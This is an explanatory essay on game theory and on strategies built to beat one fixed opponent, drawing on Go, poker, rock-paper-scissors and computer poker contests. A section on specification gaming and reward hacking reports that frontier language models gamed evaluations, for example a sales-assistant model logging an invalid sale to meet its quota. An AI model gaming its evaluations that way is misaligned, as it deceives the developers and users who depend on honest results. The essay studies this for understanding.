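# Strategies that beat only one fixed opponent: clever play or exploitation of the objective?

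## Best responses, equilibrium and what counts as exploiting an objective

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that loses to novice Go players but beats KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. Poker, rock-paper-scissors, chess and StarCraft also have strategies that beat one particular opponent and fail against most others. Such a win can look like clever play, because the strategy gets through a defence that holds against nearly everyone else. It can also look like a sign that "beat this opponent" did not capture what the designers of the contest or training run wanted. Choosing between these readings, or holding both, requires some game theory and a definition of exploiting an objective.

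### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as Go, chess or two-player poker, whatever one player gains the other loses. A strategy gives the probability of each available action in every situation a player could face. When player 1 uses strategy s1 and player 2 uses s2, player 1's average payoff is u1(s1, s2) and player 2's is −u1(s1, s2).

Suppose player 2 is a frozen opponent, one whose strategy stays the same while someone trains or prepares against it. A best response to s2 is any strategy that earns the most against it:

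BR(s2) = argmax over s1 of u1(s1, s2)

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, by Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, defines a best response to an opponent's strategy s2 as the argmax, meaning the choice of s1 that makes the payoff largest. The only opponent in this definition is s2, so a strategy's results against other opponents don't affect whether it is a best response.

Fixing one player's strategy also makes the game easier to learn. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that this turns a two-player game into a single-player problem. The opponent becomes part of the environment, like dice with fixed odds, so ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward) can search for a best response.

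A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by changing strategy alone. A zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all give player 1 the same average payoff. This is the value of the game, v1. An equilibrium strategy earns at least the value on average, whoever sits opposite, because in these games the most that player 1 can guarantee equals the least to which player 2 can hold player 1:

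max over s1 of (min over s2 of u1(s1, s2)) = min over s2 of (max over s1 of u1(s1, s2)) = v1

Exploitability is the distance by which a strategy can fall short of that guarantee:

ex(s1) = v1 − min over s2 of u1(s1, s2)

The minimum is the payoff against the worst-case opponent, who plays a best response to s1. Exploitability is zero for equilibrium strategies and positive for all others.

It follows that any player short of equilibrium has some opponent who can profit from the shortfall. Go has around 10^170 positions, too many for anyone to compute an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues therefore took for granted from the start that KataGo had weak spots, but they did not know how hard those would be to find. Computing an exact best response is equally infeasible, so researchers train an opponent instead and treat its winnings as a lower bound on how exploitable the program is.

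Exploitability is also a coarse measure in games like chess. A program that plays very well but loses to one sequence of moves is as exploitable as one that always resigns, because a worst-case opponent beats both. Timbers and colleagues suggest distinguishing such programs by how hard it is to learn to beat them, measured, for instance, by the amount of training required.

### A worked example: rock-paper-scissors

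In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The value of the game is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is uniform play, which picks each option with probability 1/3. Now suppose the opponent's strategy is fixed at 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors.

Against an opponent who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, because it beats rock and loses to scissors. Always playing rock earns 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Paper is the best response, and no mixture does better, because a mixture earns the weighted average of what its parts earn.

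An opponent who switched to scissors would win 1 per round from the paper player, so always playing paper has an exploitability of 0 − (−1) = 1, the highest possible in this game. The frozen opponent loses to the paper player but has an exploitability of only 0.25, a quarter as much.

A modest change in the opponent's play can also turn paper's profit into a loss. Always playing paper earns the opponent's share of rock minus their share of scissors. If the opponent moves a quarter of all rounds from rock to scissors, the paper player's gain of 0.25 a round becomes a loss of 0.25.

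Uniform play earns 0 against the frozen opponent and every other opponent. Its exploitability is zero, but it gains nothing from an opponent's mistakes, so it only ties with someone who plays rock every time. To profit from a particular opponent's mistakes, a player has to leave equilibrium on purpose, which is called exploitative play, and give up the safety that equilibrium provides. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) describes the same tension in poker. Equilibrium play guarantees a worst-case result but forgoes profit against weak opponents, while a best response collects that profit but becomes highly exploitable if the player has misjudged the opponent.

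A player can also compromise by choosing paper with probability q in each round and otherwise playing uniformly. Johanson and colleagues show that the payoffs of such mixtures combine linearly, so this player earns 0.25q + 0 × (1 − q) = 0.25q a round against the frozen opponent. The player loses q a round against an opponent who always plays scissors, so the exploitability is q. With q = 0.2, the player earns 0.05 a round against the frozen opponent but could lose 0.2 a round against a different one.

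Even in this small game, some strategies offer a better trade-off than the simple mixture. Playing rock one third of the time and paper two thirds earns about 0.17 with an exploitability of about 0.33, while the simple mixture would need an exploitability of 0.67 to earn as much. Poker researchers have built similar compromises on a far larger scale.

### Why "stronger" can lack a single meaning

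Rock-paper-scissors is the standard case of non-transitivity, a cycle of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, set it against its opposite. They call a game transitive if every player v has a rating f(v) and the result between v and w is simply the difference:

result(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

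In such a game, the choice of training opponent doesn't change the solution. The player who does best against w has the highest rating, and so does best against everyone. "Beat this opponent by as much as possible" and "become as strong as possible" are then the same objective. In a purely cyclic game, each player's wins against some players exactly offset its losses against others, so its average result over the whole population is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in the broad class they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other, so in most games the two objectives can have different solutions, and how much they differ depends on the size of the cyclic part.

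Common rating systems leave the cyclic part out. The Elo system, familiar from chess, gives each player one number and computes the chance of a win from the difference between two numbers:

P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))), where α is a positive constant

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a player rated 1500 who keeps losing to a player rated 1300 because the lower-rated player's style counters theirs. A pair of Elo ratings cannot show both that the first player is stronger overall and that they lose to the second. Showing both would require recording which opponents each style works against.

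*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) places real games on a spectrum between fully transitive and fully cyclic. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that the amount of cycling in a game depends on the level of play. They picture a game as a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at the top, where height stands for skill and width for the amount of cycling. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the proof, players use early moves as signals. Two players can place stones on half the board without settling the game, identify each other by those stones, and then win or lose as the cycle requires. These strategies are weak, and humans would be unlikely to play them. Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesize that among very strong players, cycles shrink and the better player mostly wins.

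The Go program from the opening sentence is hard to reconcile with that hypothesis, since KataGo beats professionals, the program beats KataGo, and most amateurs beat the program. A defender of the spinning top could reply that being near the top means being close to equilibrium, and that KataGo is not close, however well it does against people. That reply seems fair, but it implies that a long record of wins over human players does not show how near the top a program is.

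Rankings can also disagree without any cycle. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each pair. GPT-5 mini finished last, losing 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets), yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Grok 4 came third by winnings with a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, because it won very large sums from some opponents. GPT-5.2 led by both winnings and match record, but Grok 4's rank depends on which measure is used.

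A score also depends on the opponent pool, the set of opponents a strategy plays against during training or in a contest. If three players always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, they tie in a round-robin. If a second rock player joins, the paper player comes first without having improved. General strength is how well a strategy does against a wide range of competent opponents. It is less precisely defined than exploitability because it depends on which opponents someone counts as competent and how wide a range they choose.

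### What it means to exploit an objective

The usual definition of objective exploitation comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which uses the term in its title for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its main example is a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

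Krakovna and colleagues consider the flip a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm, because the algorithm found a new way to reach the objective it was given. For someone who wants stacked blocks, they consider it a failure and blame the specification, which they define broadly to include the training environment as well as the reward. By that definition, the choice of a frozen opponent is part of the specification, and choosing a bad opponent is the same kind of error as choosing a bad reward.

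Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block to Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move broke with conventional Go wisdom and was pivotal in winning the game. Both solutions surprised people and scored well on the stated objective. Krakovna and colleagues place them on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish breakthroughs from exploits. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *AI Finds A Way* that the same optimisation process produces both. We therefore can't tell which kind a solution is from the fact that it surprised people.

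Dharna and colleagues also sort exploits by whether the flaw is in the reward or the environment. If the reward is flawed, a program can score well through behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules but misses the goal. If the reward is reasonable but the environment is flawed, a program can bypass the challenge, for example by using a bug. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy. The distinction is still useful for games, because a best response, by definition, consists of legal moves. If a legal win over one opponent exploits anything beyond that opponent, it exploits the choice of objective. A program that tampers with the opponent's software or the scoreboard exploits a flaw in the environment instead.

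Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) try to sharpen the definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by comparing a proxy reward, which the program optimises, with the true reward, which the designers care about. They call the proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. In rock-paper-scissors, the payoff against the rock-heavy frozen opponent fails this test as a proxy if the true reward is the payoff against a pool that plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter each. Moving from uniform play to always playing paper raises the proxy from 0 to 0.25 and lowers the true reward from 0 to −0.25.

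The test is nearly impossible to pass in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a program may choose among all strategies, including randomised ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning it has the same value whatever happens. So "beat this opponent" is hackable in principle, as almost every objective is.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets two further requirements for a definition of hacking. It should separate reasonable proxies from rewards clearly unrelated to the goal, and it should set a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. Beating a very strong frozen Go program looks like a reasonable proxy for being good at Go, but beating a rock-paper-scissors player who overplays rock is a proxy for very little. There is also no agreed threshold for how badly a winning strategy must do against other opponents before the win counts as an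 exploit.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) give a simpler test in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. An action games the specification if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users did not intend it. Every frontier model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of their eight settings. In one setting, a language model acting as a sales assistant can reach its quota by logging an invalid sale. The test is easy to apply there because everyone knows what a valid sale is, but it is harder to apply to a game whose designers wrote "win" and never said what else they intended.

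### Three questions to keep apart

"Was it clever, or did it exploit the objective?" runs together three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

Whether the win took skill to find depends on the search that produced the strategy. That search takes one line of arithmetic against the rock-heavy opponent, but may take a great deal of computing or years of expertise against a strong program. Timbers and colleagues propose the amount of training needed as a rough measure of this difficulty. The skill may belong to whoever found the strategy rather than whoever plays it, since a player can memorise a winning line without understanding it.

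Whether the win shows general strength depends on how the strategy does against other opponents, which one can test by bringing in new opponents or changing the original one. Balduzzi and colleagues retell a story about a nineteenth-century Cambridge tutor who boasted that he was teaching the smartest boy in Britain. A colleague replied that he was teaching the best test-taker. The colleague's pupil came top in the examination but is long forgotten, while the tutor's pupil was Lord Kelvin or James Clerk Maxwell, depending on the version.

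Whether the win gave the designers what they wanted depends on their purpose, which a table of payoffs does not include. Someone who wants a strong player and someone who wants to learn where a program is weak may write down the same objective, "beat this opponent", and receive the same strategy. If that strategy lost to every novice, the person who wanted a strong player would have reason to complain, but the person looking for weaknesses might not care.

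## Poker strategies built to beat one opponent

Poker players call equilibrium play "game theory optimal", or GTO, and they routinely choose between it and exploitative play. In *Head Games*, Craig Tapscott asked three professionals about that choice. Vanessa Rousso said that a professional's actual profits come from exploitative play. Derric Haynie said that if nobody at the table made mistakes, there would be no money to win and no reason to play. Neither considers a win second-rate because it depends on one opponent's habits.

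### Reading an opponent

The professional Phil Galfond (2024), in *Want to Win in Theory, or in Real Life?*, gives an example from the last betting round. The pot holds $80, and a player has a weak hand that equilibrium strategy would use for a bluff. The player bets $80. This opponent hates folding, though, and calls 90% of the time, so the bluff earns on average

0.1 × $80 − 0.9 × $80 = −$64

Checking would have lost no additional money. Galfond concludes that the bet is bad even if the player's overall strategy is well balanced, because the player has this hand against this opponent.

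If the opponent called 60% of the time, the bluff would lose $16. At 50% it would break even. In equilibrium, the opponent calls just often enough to make bluffing and checking worth the same, so a small departure from 50% calls for a big change in play. Against someone who calls 51% of the time, each bluff loses only $1.60, but the best response is to stop bluffing altogether. Galfond says he would go from bluffing 33% of the time to between 0% and 5%. That change gains little and carries a large risk, because an opponent who notices that the bluffs have stopped can fold every middling hand, and the player's strong hands then won't get paid.

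Galfond nonetheless acts on almost any read, even a gut feeling, provided his feelings are right more often than not. Suppose a player is 80% sure that the opponent calls 60% of the time, and otherwise expects the opponent to call 50% of the time. Bluffing then loses $12.80 on average. Giving up the bluff loses nothing if the read is wrong, because bluffing and giving up earn the same when the opponent calls 50% of the time. The danger is an opponent who actually calls less than half the time, or who adjusts.

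Rousso describes an adjustment within a single hand. One player raises every time the others fold, so she reraises with weak hands, expecting a fold about 85% of the time. A third player who has noticed both habits can raise again with nothing, because her reraise no longer signals strength. Jonathan Little warns that a maximally exploitative player loses far more when an opponent adjusts quickly and correctly than the original deviation could have won.

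Galfond therefore exploits strong opponents only partially. If he thinks a good professional bluffs too often in some spot, he might raise his calling rate from 50% to 85% instead of 100%. That limits the damage from a counterattack and makes the change harder to detect. It also lets him see enough of the opponent's hands to find out whether the opponent has noticed.

These players consider it a skill to work out an opponent's habits from very few hands and to judge whether the opponent will notice the response. The best response is often simple. Matthew Janda, the third professional in *Head Games*, points out that against someone who loves to call, a player should bet strong hands aggressively and rarely bluff.

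### Building a best response from recorded hands

Johanson and colleagues removed most of the guesswork by recording a large amount of their opponents' play. Their game was two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which each player has two private cards, the players share up to five more, and all bets have fixed sizes. They measure winnings in millibets, thousandths of the smaller bet size. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets a hand. A player who is better by 10 millibets a hand typically needs over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

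The full game has about 9 × 10^17 states, too many for them to compute a best response, so they worked in a simplified game of about 6.5 billion states that treats private hands of similar strength as identical. Their method, the frequentist best response, starts by having the target program play around five million hands against a trivial opponent that calls and raises with equal probability. Such play puts the target in a wide range of situations, many of which would rarely arise if the target played against itself.

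For every decision the target makes, the method finds the matching situation in the simplified game and adds one to the count for the chosen action. If the target raised in 300 of 1,000 visits to a situation, the model raises there 30% of the time. In situations with no recorded visits, the model calls. The method then computes a best response to the model and plays it against the real program. This requires a great many hands and a long calculation, but no insight into the particular target.

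Johanson and colleagues built a response to each of seven programs. They played each response against all seven and against CFR5, a near-equilibrium strategy they computed in the same simplified game. Every response beat its own target. The most profitable was built for A60, a failed earlier attempt at an exploitative program. It won 2,170 millibets a hand from A60, nearly three times what A60 would have lost by folding every hand.

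The same response lost to all seven other opponents, by between 305 and 701 millibets a hand. The largest loss was almost as bad as always folding. The response's average over the whole field was −142, including the huge win over its target, A60. Without A60, the average drops to −472.

A60, one of the weakest programs in the field, beat every best response built for a different program, by between 48 and 557 millibets a hand. The calculation behind a best response gives no weight to plays that its target never makes, and A60 evidently makes some of them. CFR5 beat A60 by only 93 but lost to none of the seven programs, and it averaged 56.

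Small changes in the opponent mattered too. The response that won 137 against PsOpti4 lost 163 against PsOpti6, a later variant of PsOpti4. S1239 and S1399 are more closely related, since the same method produced both and they differ only in how long it ran. The response to S1399 still beat S1239, but it won 75, compared with 106 for the response built for S1239.

All these wins came from legal bets, calls and folds. The objective was to win as much as possible from one recorded program, and the method achieved that. The resulting strategy loses to A60, so the same calculation is not a way to get a good general poker player.

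### Trading some profit for safety

Suppose a player has studied an opponent's program and then learns that its designer has released a new version. The player expects the new version to play about 75% of hands as the old one did and cannot predict the rest. Johanson and colleagues represent this uncertainty with a modified game. In each hand, with probability p, the opponent must follow a model of the old version; otherwise the opponent may play anything. The player never learns which case applies. Johanson and colleagues call the player's equilibrium strategy in this game a restricted Nash response. With p = 0 it is ordinary equilibrium play, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

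Rock-paper-scissors, again with an opponent who plays rock half the time, shows what happens in between. If p is below 2/3, the opponent has enough free rounds to bring the overall mix back to one third each, and the response is uniform play. If p is above 8/9, the free rounds are too few to matter, and the response is always paper. For values in between, including 0.75, the response is rock one third of the time and paper two thirds. This strategy gave a better trade-off than the simple mixture in the earlier example.

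Johanson and colleagues prove that this is no accident. If a restricted Nash response has exploitability ε, then no strategy with exploitability of ε or less earns more against the model. The proof is short. In the modified game's equilibrium, the opponent uses the free hands to do as much harm as possible, so the player's payoff is

p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (v1 − ε)

where v1 is the value of the game. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε also earns at least v1 − ε on the free hands. If it earned more against the model as well, its total would be higher, and the original strategy would not have been a best response in the modified game.

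In poker, p was chosen for each target so that the response's exploitability in the simplified game was about 100 millibets a hand. The table compares the results with those of the full best responses. The averages cover all eight opponents, including the target.

| Target | Best response: against target | Best response: average | Restricted response: against target | Restricted response: average |
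|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

Playing more safely barely reduced profit against the three S programs. Against A60 it reduced profit by nearly three quarters, but the worst loss to any other opponent shrank from 701 to 45. When Johanson and colleagues plotted profit against exploitability for a range of values of p, the curves rose steeply at first and then flattened. Moving back from a full best response therefore removes a lot of exploitability for a small loss of profit.

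A cruder compromise is to toss a weighted coin before each hand and play either CFR5 or the best response to A60. To match the restricted response's 582 against A60, the player would need to play the best response about 23.5% of the time. By the linear rule for mixtures, this player would lose about 133 a hand to A80 and 146 to CFR5, compared with 22 and 45 for the restricted response.

The restricted response to A60 averages 78, compared with 56 for CFR5, but its lead comes entirely from including A60, the program it was built to beat. When A60 is excluded, the restricted response averages 7 and CFR5 averages 51.

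Johanson and colleagues also tested their strategies against opponents not used to build them. They gave an adaptive program four responses to choose among during 1,000-hand matches and ran it against two outside programs, BluffBot and Monash. The program won more from them than CFR5 did when its choices were restricted responses, but it did poorly when they were full best responses. Even against the four programs it had prepared for, the version with full best responses got all its advantage over CFR5 from one, A80. This is decent evidence that restricted responses exploit weaknesses many programs share, though it comes from only two outside opponents.

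### When exploitation puts nothing at risk

A restricted Nash response still accepts some exploitability. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied whether a player could exploit an opponent without becoming exploitable at all. Their paper *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* describes an algorithm that starts from an equilibrium strategy, combines it with the opponent's observed action frequencies to model the opponent, and plays a best response to that model as it changes. The algorithm had no guaranteed minimum payoff. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, report that Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that no algorithm could exploit opponents without risking the value of the game. They later disproved this in *Safe opponent exploitation* (2012).

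The disproof relies on strategies called gifts. An opponent's strategy is a gift if it is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player, so the opponent loses money even to a player who isn't trying to exploit anyone. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy earns exactly 0 against uniform play. Poker has many, such as folding an unbeatable hand, which loses money against any player. An extract in Card Player calls this passive exploitation, since the equilibrium player profits without changing strategy.

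Rock-paper-scissors with a fourth option that loses to the other three shows how an opponent's gifts can make exploitation safe. A player who mixes the original three equally still guarantees 0 a round. If the opponent picks the losing option once, the player is 1 ahead of the guarantee. The player can then risk one round of always playing paper, a strategy with an exploitability of 1. Even if the opponent answers with scissors, the player's total only falls back to 0, the value of the game.

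The algorithms keep a running account, k, of the gifts received. After each hand, the account changes as follows:

new k = k + u1(s1, t) − v1

Here s1 is the strategy the player used and t is the most damaging strategy the opponent could have been using, given the cards and actions the player saw, so the player counts only what the opponent certainly gave away. One of the algorithms plays the equilibrium until k is at least as large as the full exploitability of a best response to the model, and then switches to that response.

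"Safe" here means only that the player's expected total over the whole match cannot fall below the value of the game. It can still fall below what equilibrium play would have earned, because an equilibrium player would have kept the gifts. Risking them is worthwhile only if the player's model of the opponent is accurate.

The algorithms also need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em, a game with 10^161 decision points according to Jeary and Turrini. Instead of the value of the game, Jeary and Turrini use the worst-case payoff of the player's starting strategy as the guaranteed minimum payoff. This minimum is lower, but it holds for the imperfect strategies that real programs use. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) likewise argues that the traditional standard is too strict, because large programs are somewhat exploitable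 even before they try to exploit anyone.

A player at a real table also doesn't see the cards an opponent folds. Guo (2026) shows in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that this can ruin a model of the opponent, however many hands the player observes. Suppose an opponent who faces a bet either folds, which hides the cards, or calls, which reveals them. A player who counts only the revealed hands will estimate that the opponent never folds, whatever the true rate, and more hands will only make that estimate look more certain.

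Guo's remedy is to play to a showdown whenever the opponent doesn't fold, and to work out by subtraction how often the opponent folds each type of hand. Suppose the opponent is dealt strong and weak hands equally often. If it calls with a strong hand in 40% of all deals and with a weak hand in 10%, it must have folded a strong hand in 10% of deals and a weak hand in 40%. The opponent therefore folds 20% of its strong hands and 80% of its weak ones.

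Playing on to a showdown can itself be a deviation that loses money, so Guo restricts these probes, like all other play, to strategies whose worst-case payoff stays within a chosen margin of the starting strategy's guarantee. A bad model can then reduce the profit but cannot push the worst-case payoff below that limit. Probing takes more hands when safe play seldom reaches the situation of interest, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many. In simulations with a million hands against an opponent who folds too much in the last round, the probes raised the gain that Guo could guarantee by about 43%, compared with a model built from public actions alone.

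### Programs that learn to exploit

Two systems from 2026 learn to read opponents during play instead of preparing for one in advance. They were tested on Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, which are very small games. Kuhn poker uses a three-card deck, deals one card to each of two players, and has one betting round. Leduc hold'em uses a six-card deck and has one shared card and two betting rounds.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a neural network against past versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed opponents, including a "maniac" that almost always raises and a "calling station" that only calls. The network receives a record of every earlier hand against its current opponent. In Leduc poker, it won 1.10 big blinds a hand from the flawed opponents it had trained against and 1.16 from twelve others it had not trained against. With that record blanked out,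 the same network won 0.54 and 0.52, so about half its profit came from adapting to its opponent. In Kuhn poker, blanking out the record cut its winnings from 0.38 to 0.09 against familiar opponents and from 0.10 to 0.03 against new ones.

StratFormer, by Caen and colleagues, first learns to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy, then learns to deviate from that strategy. The more exploitable a training opponent is, the closer the network's target moves to a pure best response. Caen and colleagues tested it on Leduc against twelve opponents it had not trained against. On average, its winnings were 0.106 big blinds a hand higher than those of an equilibrium strategy dealt the same cards. Most of that gain came from the most exploitable opponent, an extreme maniac, against whom it gained 0.821. Without that opponent, the average gain is about 0.04. Against a player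 who called somewhat too often, it did 0.171 worse than the equilibrium strategy. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against someone who rarely folds, which is the mistake in Galfond's example.

These programs are less brittle than the responses to A60 and its rivals, since they handle opponents they have never played. But the opponents are artificial, and no flawed opponent in either test pool adapts to being exploited, as a human professional would. One of the Kuhn opponents does change its play, but only by switching between two styles every 50 hands.

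Both groups checked for safety by playing their program against a computed equilibrium strategy. AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even on Leduc, and StratFormer did worse than equilibrium play by 0.050 big blinds a hand. This test can miss serious weaknesses, because an equilibrium opponent profits from some mistakes but does not adapt to exploit others. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses paper breaks even against equilibrium play but has the highest possible exploitability. Measuring exploitability would require an opponent trained specifically to beat the finished program.

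### When equilibrium play takes needless risks

Equilibrium play also has a disadvantage against weak opponents, which can go beyond missed profit. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, describe Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16 games to 4. It aims for near-equilibrium play and does not try to model its opponent.

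As Black, Obscuro sometimes advances its queen's pawn on the first move, which opens a diagonal to its own king. White's queen can move onto that diagonal unseen. If Obscuro then pushes the pawn again instead of blocking, White takes the king and wins after Black's second move. Zhang and Sandholm believe that lines like this are probably part of optimal play, since a player has to take some risks against strong opponents and vary them. But these lines also give any player, however weak, some chance of beating Obscuro. Zhang and Sandholm concede that the risk may be needless against an opponent who would lose a long game anyway.

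A second example comes from an endgame in which Obscuro was slightly behind. It could sacrifice a rook and then choose between two attacks on the king, one of which would win at once with 50% probability. The sacrifice is probably the best move against a perfect opponent. But if the attack fails, Obscuro is far behind, and it would probably have beaten a weak player in a slow endgame anyway.

The disadvantage seems modest in practice. Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against human players of varying strength, and all 1,000 games against a program that moved at random. Still, the examples show why exploitability alone is a poor predictor of results against a given set of opponents. Davis (2015) reports extensive evidence from other games of this kind that exploitability can correlate weakly with one-on-one results, because it doesn't account for how likely the worst case is. Someone who must beat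 a known weak player as reliably as possible should want a strategy built to beat that player, even if a stronger player could exploit it.

### Professionals against Claudico and Libratus

Professionals have looked for this kind of weakness in poker programs. In 2015, four of them played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, and finished about 733,000 chips ahead. Programs of that generation planned for a limited set of bet sizes and treated any other bet as a nearby one. A professional who bet an unusual amount could leave the program working from the wrong pot size.

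The university's next program, Libratus, played four professionals over 120,000 hands in January 2017. The professionals compared notes in the evenings and tried odd bet sizes to find ones it handled badly. Libratus won by about 1.77 million chips, or 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who built Libratus, defended it partly with a routine that ran overnight. The routine searched for bet sizes that the professionals used often and that Libratus's existing strategy covered poorly. It then computed a near-equilibrium response to the most important of these and added it to the strategy for the next day, so a bet size that had worked could stop being useful overnight. Because Libratus did not try to exploit the professionals' own mistakes, these repairs did not open the kind of weaknesses that exploitative play creates.

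## Contests that reward beating weak entrants: computer poker and rock-paper-scissors

Claudico and Libratus each played a single match, so whoever had more chips at the end won. A contest with many entrants needs a rule for turning dozens of matches into one ranking, and the rule determines how much a huge win over a weak entrant is worth. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, eventually used two rules side by side. Under total bankroll, every program plays every other, and the program that wins the most chips overall comes first. Under instant runoff, the organisers remove the program with the lowest winnings, recalculate the others' winnings without it, and repeat until one program is left.

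Chips won from a weak entrant count in full under total bankroll scoring, but under instant runoff scoring they count only until that entrant is eliminated, which usually happens early.

### One weak entrant in 2006

*The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, gives the full results of the first contest. The game was two-player limit hold'em, and four programs entered the bankroll event: Hyperborean from the University of Alberta, Monash BPP from Monash University, and BluffBot and Teddy, both by individuals. Each pair played 40,000 hands. The organisers dealt every set of cards twice, with the seats swapped, to reduce the effect of luck. The table gives each program's winnings in small bets a hand; a player who folds every hand loses 0.75.

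| Program | vs Hyperborean | vs BluffBot | vs Monash | vs Teddy | Average | Average without Teddy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | – | 0.0514 | 0.7227 | 0.4067 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| BluffBot | −0.0514 | – | 0.5271 | −0.1895 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Monash | −0.7227 | −0.5271 | – | 1.1678 | −0.03 | −0.62 |
| Teddy | −0.4067 | 0.1895 | −1.1678 | – | −0.46 | – |

Hyperborean beat every other program, and the other three formed a cycle. Monash beat Teddy by 1.1678 small bets a hand, Teddy beat BluffBot by 0.1895, and BluffBot beat Monash by 0.5271. Teddy would have lost less to Monash by folding every hand. Hyperborean, the strongest program, won only about a third as much from Teddy as Monash did.

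That one result almost made up for Monash's two heavy defeats:

(−0.7227 − 0.5271 + 1.1678) / 3 = −0.0273

Without Teddy in the field, Monash's average would have been

(−0.7227 − 0.5271) / 2 = −0.6249

which is not much better than folding every hand.

Instant runoff would have produced the same order of finish in 2006, with Teddy leaving first, then Monash, then BluffBot. But if two more people had entered exact copies of Teddy, Monash would have averaged 0.45 and Hyperborean 0.40, so Monash would have won the bankroll event despite losing badly to both Hyperborean and BluffBot. Instant runoff would have removed the three Teddys one by one and left the other programs in the same order.

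The 2006 contest had a second event, which counted how many opponents a program beat and ignored the margins. By that rule, the programs in the table other than Hyperborean would have tied with one win each. In the actual event, Carnegie Mellon University's GS2 played instead of Teddy, and Monash lost to all three opponents.

Monash's win over Teddy was legal and far too large to be luck. It also shows a real ability, since Hyperborean could not win nearly as much from the same opponent. But the ability is narrow, and how much it raises Monash's ranking depends on how many players like Teddy enter.

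### The same two rules in 2012

By 2012 the competition awarded a title under each rule in each of its three games. A member of the Hyperborean team described the results in IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*.

In two-player no-limit hold'em, Hyperborean did not lose a match. It won the instant runoff but came second on total bankroll to Little.Rock, a program by Rod Byrnes that took a lot of chips from some of the weaker entries. Hyperborean's designers had not built it to take advantage of an opponent's weaknesses. It would be odd to call Little.Rock's win an exploit of the rule, because the total bankroll ranking is meant to reward winning heavily against weak entries, and the organisers gave a separate title for surviving against the strongest programs.

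In two-player limit hold'em, by contrast, a near-equilibrium strategy won under both rules. It was played by Slumbot, a program by the hobbyist Eric Jackson. Jackson had only low-end computers, but he stored the strategy on disk and ran the calculation for four months, which let Slumbot distinguish many more hands than its rivals could. For the bankroll event, the Hyperborean team prepared a program that generated new strategies during play to suit its opponents. It won more from a few of them, but in many cases it would have done better by keeping to its approximate equilibrium, and it finished fourth. A team member suspected that many other entries were also close to equilibrium, which would have left little to exploit.

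In the same year, the same scoring rule favoured exploitative play in one game and equilibrium play in another. A near-equilibrium program can win a bankroll event because poker opponents make mistakes that lose chips even to an equilibrium strategy, and Slumbot profited from these without taking risks. In the no-limit field, the weak entries apparently stood to lose much more to a program that targeted them.

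### How exploitable were the winners?

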